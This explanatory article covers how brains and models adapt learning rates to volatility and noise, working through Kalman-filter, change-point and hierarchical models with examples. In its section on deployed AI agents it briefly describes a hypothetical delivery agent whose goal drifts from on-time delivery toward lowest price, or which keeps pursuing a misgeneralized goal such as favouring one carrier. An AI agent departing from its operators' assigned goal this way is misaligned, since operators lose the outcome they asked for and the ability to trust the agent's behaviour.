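# Learning rate adaptation to volatility and noise in brains and in deployed AI agents

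## How much should one surprising result change a belief?

Learning rate adaptation means adjusting how much a learner changes an estimate when an outcome differs from what it expected. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how people and animals do this. Engineers face the same problem when they build software that keeps learning after release.

The same surprising result can call for opposite responses, depending on its cause. Suppose a drive to work that usually takes 30 minutes took 50 this morning. If a truck had broken down on the road, the driver should take the same route tomorrow and expect 30 minutes again. If months of road works have just started, the driver should expect 50 minutes from now on and look for another route. Pulcu and Browning use a similar example in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*. Often the driver sees only the traffic, not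 its cause. A run of slow mornings then suggests a lasting change, while times that vary widely from day to day are a reason to stay on the usual route.

### The error-driven update

Many models of this kind of learning rest on one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate is the fraction of that error by which the learner moves its estimate, from 0 (ignore the outcome) to 1 (adopt it outright). Psychologists call the version with a constant rate the Rescorla-Wagner model. Part of its appeal is that it needs little memory. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025) note in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* that the learner has to store only its current prediction and can discard past outcomes.

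Two drivers start out expecting a 30-minute trip. One has a learning rate of 0.1 and the other 0.8. The table shows, after each of three mornings, how long each driver expects the next trip to take.

| Morning | Broken-down truck: actual time | Estimate at rate 0.1 | Estimate at rate 0.8 | Road works: actual time | Estimate at rate 0.1 | Estimate at rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 50 | 32.0 | 46.0 |
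| 2 | 30 | 31.8 | 33.2 | 50 | 33.8 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 31.6 | 30.6 | 50 | 35.4 | 49.8 |

After the first morning, neither learner can tell whether a truck or road works caused the delay. If it was the truck, the slow learner's forecast for the second morning is wrong by 2 minutes and the fast learner's by 16. If it was road works, the slow learner is wrong by 18 minutes and the fast one by 4, and after three mornings of 50 minutes the slow learner still expects only about 35. The fast learner's error from the truck shrinks quickly, and after the third morning its estimate is the better of the two. But a high learning rate produces a new error after every chance delay, so the estimate never settles on a road with many of them.

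Rearranging the same rule shows why. The new estimate equals (1 − rate) × old estimate + rate × outcome, so each earlier outcome loses a fixed share of its weight with every new one. The latest two outcomes carry 96% of the weight at a rate of 0.8, but only 19% at a rate of 0.1. The rate therefore determines how much past outcomes count, and no constant rate suits both the truck and the road works. Soltani and Izquierdo (2019), in *Adaptive learning under expected and unexpected uncertainty*, call this the adaptability-precision tradeoff. A learner can ease it by raising the rate after unexpected events and lowering it while the world is stable, if it can tell which situation it is in.

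### Volatility, noise and estimation uncertainty

The best rate depends on how the world behaves and on how much the learner already knows about it. For the world's part, Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use a standard formal picture with two sources of randomness:

true value today = true value yesterday + a random step

outcome today = true value today + random scatter

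In a random-walk model, the true value drifts a little on every trial. Volatility is the variance of these steps, and noise, which Piray and Daw call stochasticity, is the variance of the observations around the true value. In change-point models, the true value stays steady between abrupt jumps, and volatility is how often the jumps occur.

A learner should use a higher learning rate when volatility is high, because the true value has changed since the older outcomes. When noise is high, the rate should be lower, because any single outcome is a poor guide to the true value. Both volatility and noise make outcomes more variable and surprises larger, so the learner cannot tell from the size of one surprise which of them caused it.

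Estimation uncertainty is how unsure the learner still is about the current true value, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Someone who moved to town last week and someone who has driven the same road for ten years face the same volatility and noise, but the newcomer should learn far more from today's trip. On a road that never changes, the natural estimate is the average of all trips so far. Keeping a running average is a form of error-driven updating, with a learning rate of 1 for the first trip, 1/2 for the second and 1/10 for the tenth. A real change makes the learner more uncertain again, so the learning rate should go back up. Bruckner and colleagues give the example of a bakery that hires a new pastry chef, which leaves its regular customers unsure how good the pastries are.

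Noise and estimation uncertainty are easy to confuse because both leave the learner unsure of the next outcome. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, separate them by asking what would remain after the best possible learning. Noise, which they call risk, would remain in full, but estimation uncertainty would not. They contrast a learner who tracks these quantities separately with simple reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which uncertainty is a single quantity, the expected size of the prediction error. Some versions of this method adjust their learning rate according to the total size of recent errors. This works when the errors come from change, but when they come from noise, it raises the learning rate when the rate should fall.

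Whether an event counts as noise also depends on what is being forecast. The broken-down truck changed the road for an hour or two, so a navigation app predicting the next ten minutes should treat it as a change, while a driver planning tomorrow's trip should treat it as noise. In *Specifying the timescale of early life unpredictability*, a study of children's homes, Farkas, Baptista and colleagues (2024) use timescale to separate noise from volatility. They count irregular bedtimes as noise, and house moves and changes in a mother's job as volatility. The rule is rough, since a true value can also drift slightly every day, but it shows that "noise" and "volatility" have a clear meaning only after someone has chosen the quantity to estimate.

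Misattribution means mistaking noise for change, or change for noise. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) describes its two extreme forms. A noise-blind learner cannot represent variation in noise, so it attributes all of it to volatility and learns faster as outcomes become noisier. A volatility-blind learner attributes real change to noise, so it learns more slowly as the world changes faster. Both adjust their learning rate in the wrong direction, rather than merely failing to adjust it. Experimental results conflict on how far people in general mistake noise for volatility.

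### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

Much of the literature uses an older pair of terms from *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005). Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a prediction in a familiar setting. For example, a regular viewer of the weather forecast knows roughly how often it is wrong. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the setting itself changes, as when the onset of El Niño makes the forecast much worse than usual. Yu and Dayan proposed that, in the brain, acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and norepinephrine signals unexpected uncertainty.

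They worked the idea out on a task with colored arrows. Arrows of several colors point left or right, and one color predicts, imperfectly, on which side a light will appear. From time to time the experimenter switches the predictive color without warning. When the trusted arrow points the wrong way, the learner has to decide between an ordinary miss and a switch. In the model, let *e* be the learner's estimate of how often the arrow misses and *u* its doubt that this is still the right arrow. The learner should assume a switch when

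*u* > *e* / (0.5 + *e*)

For an arrow that misses 1% of the time, the threshold is about 0.02, and a single miss may cross it. If the arrow misses 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.375, and one more miss is only weak evidence of a change. The learner therefore judges a possible change against the noise it is used to. Soltani and Izquierdo make the same point with traffic, where a delay that would be alarming in the small town of Hanover may be routine in Los Angeles.

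Yu and Dayan conceded that the line between expected and unexpected uncertainty is "rather blurred", because a learner with more experience and a better model comes to expect what was once unexpected. They also acknowledged that their expected uncertainty combines ignorance, which experience reduces, with inherent randomness, which it cannot. This second problem is more serious for learning rates. Ignorance calls for faster learning and randomness for slower, so high expected uncertainty alone does not determine whether the rate should rise or fall.

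Later usage added to the confusion by treating unexpected uncertainty and volatility as synonyms. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu, 2025) still does this, although *Different varieties of uncertainty in human decision-making* (Bland and Schaefer, 2012) had already explained why they differ. For example, a restaurant might have a diner's favorite dish on 8 visits out of 10, until the owner replaces the chef and the figure drops to 2 in 10. The diner should learn quickly for a few visits after this one unexpected change and then slow down again. If a manager instead keeps rewriting the menu, so that the chance of finding the dish is 0.9 one week, 0.2 the next and 0.7 the week after, the diner should keep the learning rate high for as long as this continues, and can come to expect the changes. Volatility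 can therefore be high even when change no longer surprises the learner, and one severe shock can still occur when volatility is very low.

Soltani and Izquierdo reject as impractical a strict reading in which only the first such reversal is unexpected, because nobody can say when reversals stop being unexpected. They reserve "volatility" for changes that actually happen, whether or not the learner notices them, and "unexpected uncertainty" for change as the learner perceives it. The distinction is worth keeping because a learner can be wrong about volatility only if volatility is separate from the learner's estimate of it.

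### Where a deployed AI agent can learn

Machine learning researchers use different terms for this problem. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concept drift, a structural change in the process that generates the data, from sporadic anomalies. It also describes the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a system must change enough to learn new things but not so readily that it forgets what it knew.

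The dilemma now extends to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, for instance by searching files or operating other software. A continually learning agent acts in the world and keeps changing after release. This change can happen in four places.

One is the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed between uses unless someone trains the model further. Engineers also use the term "learning rate" in training, for the size of the step the weights take to reduce an error. This matches the fraction in the error-driven update only in simple cases, such as a single estimate trained on squared error. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most language model agents run with frozen weights because of the cost and complexity of updating them repeatedly, so they can adapt only through their input.

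That input can come from a stored memory, which is a collection of notes, past cases or procedures kept outside the model. The agent writes to it after one task and consults it before a later one. The input also includes everything else in the context window, the text the model can consider at once. An error message there can change the agent's next step, but its influence ends with the session unless the agent saves it. The fourth place is a recurrent state, which only some networks have. It is a set of internal values that the network carries between steps and updates with every input, while its weights stay fixed.

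An agent can change its behavior while its weights stay frozen. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), such an agent used an external memory to learn from verdicts on its work and from later corrections. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a baseline that retrieved from a fixed set of documents. Using the memory also led to solutions for 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in such agents as updating the model's parameters, the persistent state around the model, or both. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides the part outside the model into memory, skills and protocols. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that updating the weights by reinforcement learning can also refine how agents use the experience they have retained.

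An observer can measure an AI agent's effective learning rate by dividing the change in its estimate by the prediction error that preceded it, even when the agent learns through notes in a memory file and nobody has set a numerical rate. Fang and Piray did much the same with people who moved a bucket on a screen to catch falling bags of coins. A note such as "this supplier delivers late", written after one late parcel, works like a rate near 1 if the agent follows it on every later order and like a rate of 0 if the agent never retrieves it. Software agents also face the tradeoff between adapting quickly and filtering out noise. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) simulated agents that discount old evidence at different speeds. One with a memory of roughly 20 observations gave noisy estimates but adapted rapidly when the true value shifted halfway through, while one with a memory of roughly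 1,000 filtered out the noise but lagged behind the shift.

Feedback can change what an agent pursues as well as what it predicts. Suppose operators tell an agent to get parcels delivered on time at a reasonable price. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal, as when months of comments about cost lead the agent to pursue only the lowest price. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a wrong goal that matched the right one in training. If one carrier was always the punctual one in training, the agent may have learned to favor that carrier, and it will do so skillfully even in a city where the carrier is slow. Rigid misgeneralization is continuing to act on such a goal or rule after evidence shows that it no longer fits, as when the agent keeps booking the same carrier while late parcels pile up.

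Goal drift resembles learning too much from noise, and rigid misgeneralization resembles learning too little from change. The resemblance may be superficial, since an agent's goal may not be an estimate of anything, and an agent can ignore evidence for reasons unrelated to its learning rate. But if it holds, a fixed learning rate that protects against one failure would leave the agent more exposed to the other. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need to infer whether a surprise came from noise or from a real change, as brains are said to do.

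## The best learning rate when volatility and noise are known

Choosing a learning rate is easiest when the learner already knows how fast the world changes and how noisy its outcomes are. If the changes and the noise are both Gaussian (they follow a bell curve), the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, gives the smallest possible average squared error. It is the error-driven update with a learning rate that the learner recalculates for every outcome.

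Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, asked players of a computer game to move a bucket to catch bags of coins that an unseen bird dropped. The bird moved a little at random between drops, and wind blew each bag off course. The volatility, *v*, is the variance of the bird's steps, and the noise, *s*, is the variance of the wind's effect. The players had to infer both, but suppose one of them knew *v* and *s*.

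### How the Kalman filter sets the rate

This player tracks an estimate of the bird's position and the estimation uncertainty *w*, which is the variance of the error in that estimate. Between drops the bird takes a step that is equally likely to go left or right, so the estimate stays the same, but the uncertainty grows from *w* to *w* + *v*.

Then a bag lands, and the player moves the estimate by some fraction *a* of the prediction error. Part of the old error remains, and part of the wind's effect enters the estimate. Since the two are independent, the expected squared error after the update is

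(1 − *a*)² (*w* + *v*) + *a*² *s*

A small *a* leaves most of the old error in place, while a large *a* lets in most of the wind. The sum is smallest when

*a* = (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*)

This is the Kalman filter's learning rate. Putting it back into the expression above gives the uncertainty that remains after the update:

new *w* = (1 − *a*) (*w* + *v*)

Piray and Daw give the same equations in their earlier theoretical paper. For example, suppose *w* is 12, *v* is 4 and *s* is 16. The bird's step raises the uncertainty to 16, which equals the noise, so the learning rate is 16/32, or 0.5. If the bag lands 10 units to the right of the estimate, the player moves the estimate 5 units to the right. The uncertainty then falls to 8. Before the next bag, the bird's step raises it to 12, so the learning rate is 12/28, or 0.43.

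The learning rate is the share of the prediction error's variance, *w* + *v* + *s*, that comes from not knowing where the bird is. Volatility raises this share because it adds to both that part and the total, while noise lowers it because it adds only to the total.

### The steady state

Every outcome reduces the player's uncertainty, and every step of the bird restores some of it. If *v* is zero, the uncertainty only shrinks, and the learning rate keeps falling toward zero, as it does for a running average. If *v* is above zero, the two effects eventually balance. For example, if a new player starts very unsure, with *w* at 100, in a game where *v* is 4 and *s* is 16, the learning rates for the first five bags are 0.87, 0.53, 0.44, 0.41 and 0.40. After that, the rate barely changes.

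To find the level at which it settles, let *P* stand for *w* + *v*, the uncertainty just before a bag lands. In the steady state, *P* must be the same before every bag, so what an outcome removes must equal what the next step adds. That condition reduces to *P*² = *vP* + *vs*, which gives

*P* = (*v* + √(*v*² + 4*vs*)) / 2

best rate = *P* / (*P* + *s*)

The best learning rate depends only on the ratio of volatility to noise. If *v* and *s* both double, outcomes become more scattered but the best rate stays the same.

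Once the learning rate has settled, the Kalman filter is the same as the constant-rate update, which statisticians call exponential smoothing. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) converts the steady rate into a memory length of −1 / ln(1 − rate) trials, the time an outcome takes to lose about 63% of its weight.

Piray and Daw's game had four conditions, which combined a slow or fast bird (*v* = 4 or 49) with a light or strong wind (*s* = 16 or 64). The table gives the steady state for each. The last column is the standard deviation of a player's prediction errors at the best rate.

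| Condition | *P* | Best rate | Memory length (trials) | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow bird, light wind (*v* = 4, *s* = 16) | 10.2 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Slow bird, strong wind (*v* = 4, *s* = 64) | 18.1 | 0.22 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Fast bird, light wind (*v* = 49, *s* = 16) | 61.7 | 0.79 | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| Fast bird, strong wind (*v* = 49, *s* = 64) | 85.6 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 12.2 |

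The two middle rows have almost the same typical prediction error, about 9 units, but their best learning rates are 0.22 and 0.79. A learner therefore can't tell from the size of recent errors alone which of the two rates to use.

### What a wrong fixed rate costs

Suppose that a player picks one learning rate *a* and never changes it. The squared error still shrinks to (1 − *a*)² of its old size with each update, the wind still adds *a*²*s*, and the bird's next step still adds *v*. The expected squared error just before each bag therefore settles at

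(*a*²*s* + *v*) / (*a*(2 − *a*))

This equals *P* at the best rate. The next table shows the error in each condition at the best rate and at three fixed rates.

| Condition | Best rate | Fixed at 0.22 | Fixed at 0.5 | Fixed at 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 4, *s* = 16 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| *v* = 4, *s* = 64 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 46 |
| *v* = 49, *s* = 16 | 62 | 127 | 71 | 62 |
| *v* = 49, *s* = 64 | 86 | 133 | 87 | 93 |

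Swapping the learning rates of the two middle conditions more than doubles the squared error in both. With a fast bird and a light wind, a rate of 0.22 raises the error from 62 to 127. About 2 of the 127 comes from the wind, and the rest is lag, the distance the estimate trails behind the bird. With a slow bird and a strong wind, a rate of 0.79 raises the error from 18 to 46, of which about 42 comes from the player mistaking wind for the bird's movement.

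A middling rate of 0.5 does much better. Its error is about 1% above the minimum with a fast bird and strong wind, 4% with a slow bird and light wind, 15% with a fast bird and light wind, and 47% with a slow bird and strong wind. Averaged over all four conditions, its error is about 11% higher than if the best rate were used in each. Adapting the learning rate therefore matters most to a learner whose environment changes between extremes of volatility and noise, while one that meets only moderate mixtures of the two could keep a fixed rate with little added error.

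Learning too slowly can also cause much larger errors than learning too fast. A player with a rate of 1 puts the bucket wherever the last bag fell, so the squared error never exceeds *v* + *s*. As the rate approaches zero, the error grows without limit, because the bird keeps wandering and the bucket hardly follows. With a slow bird and a strong wind, a rate of 1 gives an error of 68 and a rate of 0.01 gives about 200, even though the best rate in this case is low.

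The formula assumes that the bird is equally likely to step either way. With a low rate, a steady trend is harder to track than random steps. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) shows that, for small rates, the penalty for lag grows in proportion to 1/*a* when the steps average out to zero and to 1/*a*² when they do not. If a bird always moves 2 units to the right, its squared step is 4, the same as the slow bird's on average. But a player with a rate of 0.22 would trail it by about 9 units, which adds roughly 82 to the squared error, while random steps of the same size add about 10. The usual remedy for a trend is to estimate the slope as well as the position.

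The same tradeoff holds beyond a game with one moving target. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total error of a more general algorithm with a constant step size, the engineers' counterpart of the learning rate. The limit includes a noise term that grows with the step size, a lag term that shrinks as the step size grows, and a term for the error in the starting estimate. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) finds a similar limit for a method of training models on changing data. Choosing a good constant step size can reduce the sum of noise and lag, but cannot make it arbitrarily small.

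Volatility can be known and still change over time. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) uses a one-dimensional tracking problem in which the target drifts faster at some times than at others. The best step size rises and falls with the speed of the drift, and the paper credits Richard Sutton with working out in 1981 how to compute it. The Kalman filter can also handle changing volatility if someone supplies the current values of *v* and *s* on every trial.

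### When the true value jumps

Many real quantities stay stable for a while and then change suddenly. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) gives the example of a monkey that returns to the same foraging spot until the fruit tree there dies. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* uses a fictional stock whose price scatters around $10 until an event such as a court ruling raises the average to $20. A trader with a fixed learning rate can predict the price accurately before the jump but predicts it badly just afterward.

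If the trader knew when the last jump had happened, the best forecast would be the average of all prices since then. Without that knowledge, an exact Bayesian calculation has to consider every possible date for the last jump. The list grows by one with each new price, so after 100 prices there are 101 possibilities.

In 2010, Nassar and three colleagues published an approximation that needs much less computation, the reduced Bayesian model. It replaces the list with a single expected run length, which is roughly how many recent outcomes still count. The model allows for two possibilities at each new outcome. If the true value has just jumped, the old data are useless, so the best estimate is the new outcome itself and the learning rate should be 1. If it has not jumped, the learner should average the new outcome with the earlier ones, using a learning rate equal to the relative uncertainty,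 τ. This is the share of the expected surprise that comes from not knowing the true value precisely, and it plays the same role as the Kalman filter's learning rate.

The model weights the two cases by the change-point probability, Ω, which is the probability that a jump has just occurred:

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω) τ

Bayes' rule gives the change-point probability:

Ω = *H* × *U* / (*H* × *U* + (1 − *H*) × *N*)

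Here *H* is the hazard rate, the chance of a jump on any one trial. *U* is the likelihood of the current outcome if a jump occurred, and *N* is its likelihood if none did. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, which uses the same model, notes that earlier studies called Ω unexpected uncertainty. Yu and Dayan use the same term, but Ω refers to a single trial and can fall to almost zero on the next.

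McGuire, Nassar and colleagues (2014), in *Functionally dissociable influences on learning rate in a dynamic environment*, applied the model to a game in which a hidden helicopter drops bags of money along a line from 0 to 300. The helicopter usually stays in place but occasionally jumps to a random new position. The bags scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 in some rounds and 25 in others. The researchers set *H* to 0.1. After a jump, any position is equally likely, so *U* is 1/300 wherever the bag lands. *N* follows a bell curve around the current estimate, slightly wider than the scatter of the bags because the estimate may be a little off.

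A player has a relative uncertainty of 0.1, the weight that a running average gives to its tenth outcome. In a round with a scatter of 10, a bag lands 10 units from the player's estimate. The density at that distance is about 0.024 without a jump, more than seven times the 1/300 with one. Jumps are also rare, so the change-point probability is only 0.015. The learning rate is 0.015 + 0.985 × 0.1, or about 0.11, and the player moves the estimate by about 1 unit.

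If the bag instead lands 50 units away, the density without a jump drops to about 0.0000005, while the density after a jump is still 1/300. The change-point probability and the learning rate are both above 0.99. The player should move almost the full 50 units and, in effect, start again from the latest bag.

| Size of the error | Scatter of 10: chance of a jump | Learning rate | Scatter of 25: chance of a jump | Learning rate |
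|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 50 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The right half of the table shows how the meaning of an error depends on noise. When the bags fall close together, a miss of 50 units is nearly conclusive evidence of a jump. When they scatter widely, the same miss implies only about a one in eight chance of a jump, and the player should move the estimate by about 11 units.

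A jump also raises the learning rate on the trials that follow it. After the error of 50 in the low-noise round, the relative uncertainty rises from 0.1 to about 0.5, because the player now has only one useful outcome. If the next bag lands close by, the learning rate is about 0.5, and it keeps falling as more bags land near the new position. The change-point probability causes the initial spike in the learning rate, which then declines more slowly because of the relative uncertainty.

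These calculations require a value for *H*, but the model is not very sensitive to it. When McGuire and colleagues halved or doubled the assumed hazard rate, the resulting series of change-point probabilities and relative uncertainties had median correlations of at least 0.98 with the originals. The choice can still matter for a single error, especially one of medium size. Lowering *H* from 0.1 to 0.04, for example, would reduce the best learning rate for the error of 30 in the low-noise round from 0.42 to about 0.26.

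### Why the same error calls for different responses

The Kalman filter's learning rate doesn't depend on the size of the prediction error. With a slow bird and a light wind, the player moves the estimate by 39% of the error, whether the error is 5 or 15. This may seem odd after the helicopter, since an error of 15 is about three times the typical size for this bird and wind.

This is because the bird's steps in a random walk and the gusts of wind both follow bell curves, so a very large step is as implausible as a very large gust. The most likely explanation of a big error is a fairly big contribution from each, in the same proportion as for a small error. A helicopter's jump, however, can cover any distance. A miss of 50 units is no less likely after a jump than a miss of 10, but it is far less likely to come from scatter alone. As the error grows, a jump soon becomes the only reasonable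 explanation.

In a random walk, a large error moves the estimate further without raising the learning rate, as long as the learner knows *v* and *s*. If the learner has to infer them, a large error may also raise the estimated volatility, and so raise the learning rate a little. In simulations in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, a model that assumed a random walk kept a fairly stable learning rate, slightly above 0.5, for errors of all sizes.

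Using the wrong rule increases error in either kind of world. Suppose that the helicopter has a 10% chance of jumping on every trial and that the bags scatter by 10 units. The constant rate with the lowest average squared error is then about 0.9, because the large errors after rare long jumps outweigh the errors from noise. A player who used it would recover quickly from each jump, but would follow every stray bag in between. During a long stretch without jumps, the squared error would stay near 80, whereas averaging the last ten bags would bring it down to 10. The opposite mistake is to use the change-point rule in a world that drifts. If each step is small compared with the noise, the player dismisses the first signs of movement as scatter and falls behind until the gap is large enough to look like a jump.

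The change-point rule also depends on noise rarely producing extreme outcomes. If a broken release hatch sometimes dropped a bag at a random spot while the helicopter stayed still, a miss of 50 units could be an accident unrelated to where the next bag will land. Where such accidents are more common than jumps, the player should learn less from a very large error than from a moderate one. So to set the best learning rate, the learner has to know how much volatility and noise there is and what form each takes.

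## Telling change from noise by outcomes alone

The Kalman filter needs values for volatility and noise, but usually nobody supplies them. In the game with the unseen bird, the player has to estimate both from where the bags land.

The spread of the outcomes isn't enough to tell volatility from noise, since both increase it. For example, one game might have a fast bird and a light wind, with a volatility *v* of 49 and a noise *s* of 16. Another might have a slow bird and a stronger wind, with *v* at 4 and *s* at 38.5. In both games, the landing point typically shifts by 9 units from one bag to the next, but the best learning rate is about 0.79 in the first game and 0.27 in the second.

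### What the order of outcomes reveals

Noise and change do differ in the order of the outcomes they produce. Suppose several bags land at 0 and the next one lands at 9. If a gust of wind caused this, the following bags will land near 0 again, as in 0, 9, 0, 0. If the bird moved, they will land near 9, as in 0, 9, 9, 9. The gust produces a change of +9 and then one of −9, while the bird's move produces only the +9.

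The same reasoning works for a whole random walk. Each change from one outcome to the next has three independent parts:

change = bird's latest step + latest wind − previous wind

The step has variance *v* and each wind term has variance *s*, so the variance of a change is *v* + 2*s*. Two successive changes share only the wind on the middle bag, which enters the first change with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so their covariance is −*s*.

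Solving these two equations shows that the noise is the negative of the covariance, and the volatility is the variance plus twice the covariance. The table applies these formulas to the two games.

| | Fast bird, light wind | Slow bird, stronger wind |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility *v* | 49 | 4 |
| Noise *s* | 16 | 38.5 |
| Variance of a change | 81 | 81 |
| Covariance of successive changes | −16 | −38.5 |
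| Correlation of successive changes | −0.20 | −0.48 |
| Best learning rate | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The correlation in the table is −*s* / (*v* + 2*s*). It is 0 when all the variation comes from the bird and −0.5 when it comes from the wind. Like the best learning rate, it depends only on the ratio of volatility to noise, so a player who knew the correlation exactly could calculate the best rate.

Piray and Daw made the argument in 2021 using the outcomes themselves rather than the changes between them. A step by the bird affects every later bag, so it makes neighboring outcomes more alike. A gust affects only one bag, so it adds to the variance but not to the covariance between neighbors. Volatility therefore raises the correlation between successive outcomes, and noise lowers it. The changes are easier to work with because a random walk has no fixed range, and the correlation between its outcomes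 rises as the record grows.

A learner can also find the signal in its own prediction errors by multiplying each error by the one before it. Suppose a player with a learning rate of 0.2 expects the bag at 0, and the bird moves to 10 and stays there. The first error is +10 and the second is +8, so their product is positive. Now suppose a player with a rate of 0.8 also expects the bag at 0, but a gust carries one bag to 10 and the next lands at 0. The errors are +10 and −8, so the product is negative. In a random walk, the average product is positive when a constant learning rate is too low, negative when it is too high, and zero when it is right. In their 2024 paper, Piray and Daw used the sign of this product as a trial-by-trial clue to whether volatility or noise had caused the recent errors.

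### Why short records mislead

A player has to estimate the correlation from a limited number of bags. By a standard large-sample approximation, an estimate from 20 changes has a standard error of about 0.21 in the first game and 0.16 in the second, while the true correlations are only 0.28 apart. A player who picked the game whose true correlation was closer to the estimate would be wrong roughly one time in four or five. With 100 changes, the player would be wrong about one time in twenty.

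Slow learning rates are especially hard to set this way, because a small error in the correlation makes a large difference to the rate when noise dominates. A correlation of −0.40 implies a best rate of 0.50, but −0.45 implies 0.37 and −0.49 implies 0.18. In the game with the slow bird, more than a third of records with 50 changes would have a correlation below −0.5, for which the simple formula gives a negative volatility, which is impossible.

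The whole record gives a better estimate than the correlation between neighboring changes alone. But after 50 outcomes from the slow bird, even an ideal analysis would estimate the best rate of 0.27 with a standard error of about 0.10. Experiments often use blocks of about this length. Pulcu and Browning, for example, changed the conditions every 60 trials. Waiting for more data has a drawback if the volatility or the noise may change in the meantime, because a long record then mixes old conditions with new ones.

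### What binary outcomes take away

Many experiments have only two outcomes, such as a win or no win, so the learner can't use the size of a surprise to tell change from noise. The probability of winning also determines the noise, meaning the variance of the outcomes. An option that wins 80% of the time has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and one that wins 50% of the time has a variance of 0.25. Piray and Daw pointed out in 2021 that an experimenter therefore can't change the noise without changing the probability of winning.

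Noise is again a separate quantity when the outcome is an imperfect sign of something hidden. In a game by Fang and Piray, an unseen sea lion leaves treasure on one side of a beach. The sea lion usually stays on the same side but sometimes switches (volatility), and waves sometimes carry the treasure to the other side (noise). *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* uses a hidden Markov model for such cases, in which an unseen state switches at random and each outcome reveals it only imperfectly.

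The correlation rule for random walks doesn't carry over to this game. If *h* is the chance that the sea lion switches and *q* is the chance that waves move the treasure, the correlation between outcomes *k* trials apart is

(1 − 2*q*)² × (1 − 2*h*)^*k*

Here volatility and noise both lower the correlation between successive outcomes. That correlation is 0.32 both when switches occur on 5% of trials and waves on 20%, and when switches occur on 20% and waves on about 13%. The two cases differ only in how quickly the correlation fades. Between outcomes two trials apart, it is 0.29 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. Over the 40 trials in each of Fang and Piray's blocks, chance variation can easily hide a gap of that size.

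The rule changes because the sea lion moves between only two places. In a random walk, higher volatility carries the true value further from where it started, so outcomes close together in time are more clearly alike than outcomes far apart. On the beach, more frequent switching only shortens the runs of similar outcomes. The same applies to the many experiments in which a reward probability flips between two fixed levels.

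### Models that infer volatility only

A Bayesian model starts with assumptions about how outcomes arise and uses them to infer hidden quantities from the outcomes. The early models of learning in changing environments inferred volatility this way, but not noise.

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, built an influential model of a learner for a task in which a reward lies behind either a blue or a green option. The learner infers the probability that the reward is behind blue, and the volatility, which sets how far this probability may drift from one trial to the next. It also infers how fast the volatility itself may change, which Behrens and colleagues describe as distrust in its constancy. The greater this distrust, the more readily the learner infers that a calm environment has become volatile.

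The learner keeps a three-dimensional grid, in which every cell stands for one combination of the three values and holds the probability that this combination is correct. At the start, all cells are equally likely. On each trial the learner

- spreads some probability to neighboring levels of volatility, since the volatility may have changed;
- spreads some probability to neighboring reward probabilities, and spreads it further in cells with high volatility;
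- multiplies each cell by the probability of the outcome that occurred, and rescales the grid so that the total is 1.

The learner's prediction for the next trial is the average reward probability over the whole grid. The learner does not have to store earlier outcomes, because the grid summarizes everything it needs from them.

The learner behaves as if it had a learning rate, although none appears in these steps. Suppose that blue has been right about 80% of the time and then green is right five times in a row. The chance of that run is about 0.0003 if the probability of blue is still 0.8, but roughly a thousand times higher, 0.33, if it has dropped to 0.2. The cells that allow a large drift therefore gain probability. These cells also spread their probability more widely before the next outcome, so that outcome moves the prediction further.

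Behrens and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which the reward probability stays constant until it jumps to a new random value. The two versions predicted different choices on only 9 of 580 trials, so the exact form of change mattered little, at least for this task. The grid is a bigger practical problem, because the calculation for a single trial runs over five dimensions. The model shows what an ideal learner would conclude, but explains little about how a brain could do the same.

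The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which Christoph Mathys and colleagues introduced in 2011, replaces the grid with a few short update rules. Its common form has three levels. The lowest is the outcome, the middle is the current tendency toward that outcome, and the highest is the volatility of that tendency. The upper two levels drift at random, and the volatility sets the size of the tendency's drift. After each outcome, the filter corrects its estimates of the tendency and the volatility, using the prediction error from the level below each one. It gives the error more weight when the information from below is precise and less when the current estimate is already precise. If the estimated tendency moves further than expected, the estimated volatility rises, which raises the learning rate for later outcomes.

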